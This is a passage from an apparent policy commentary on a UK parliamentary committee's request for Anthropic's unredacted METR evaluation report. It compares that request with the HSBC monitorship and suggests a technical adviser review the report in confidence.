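A regulator with an unredacted copy could order the company to change, which neither an evaluator nor a reviewer can do. But the HSBC case shows the risk of leaving everything to the regulator. The Justice Department had all 1,000 pages of the monitor's report when it let its agreement with the bank expire in December 2017 and dropped the charges. That may have been the right decision, but the public couldn't compare it with the monitor's findings.

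British MPs are now trying to get an official copy of METR's report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version on 27 November. The company refused on 4 December. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, conceded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity could justify withholding material from publication but did not prevent the company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

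Byrne's argument is sound in principle, especially as Anthropic has already shown the evidence to one outside organisation. But the company has some reason to be nervous. In 2018 another Commons committee ordered the founder of an American software firm, who was visiting London, to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and then published about 250 pages of them. Few MPs could judge METR's evidence without expert help anyway. The committee could instead send a technical adviser to read the report at Anthropic's London office, without taking a copy, and then tell its members in private whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.
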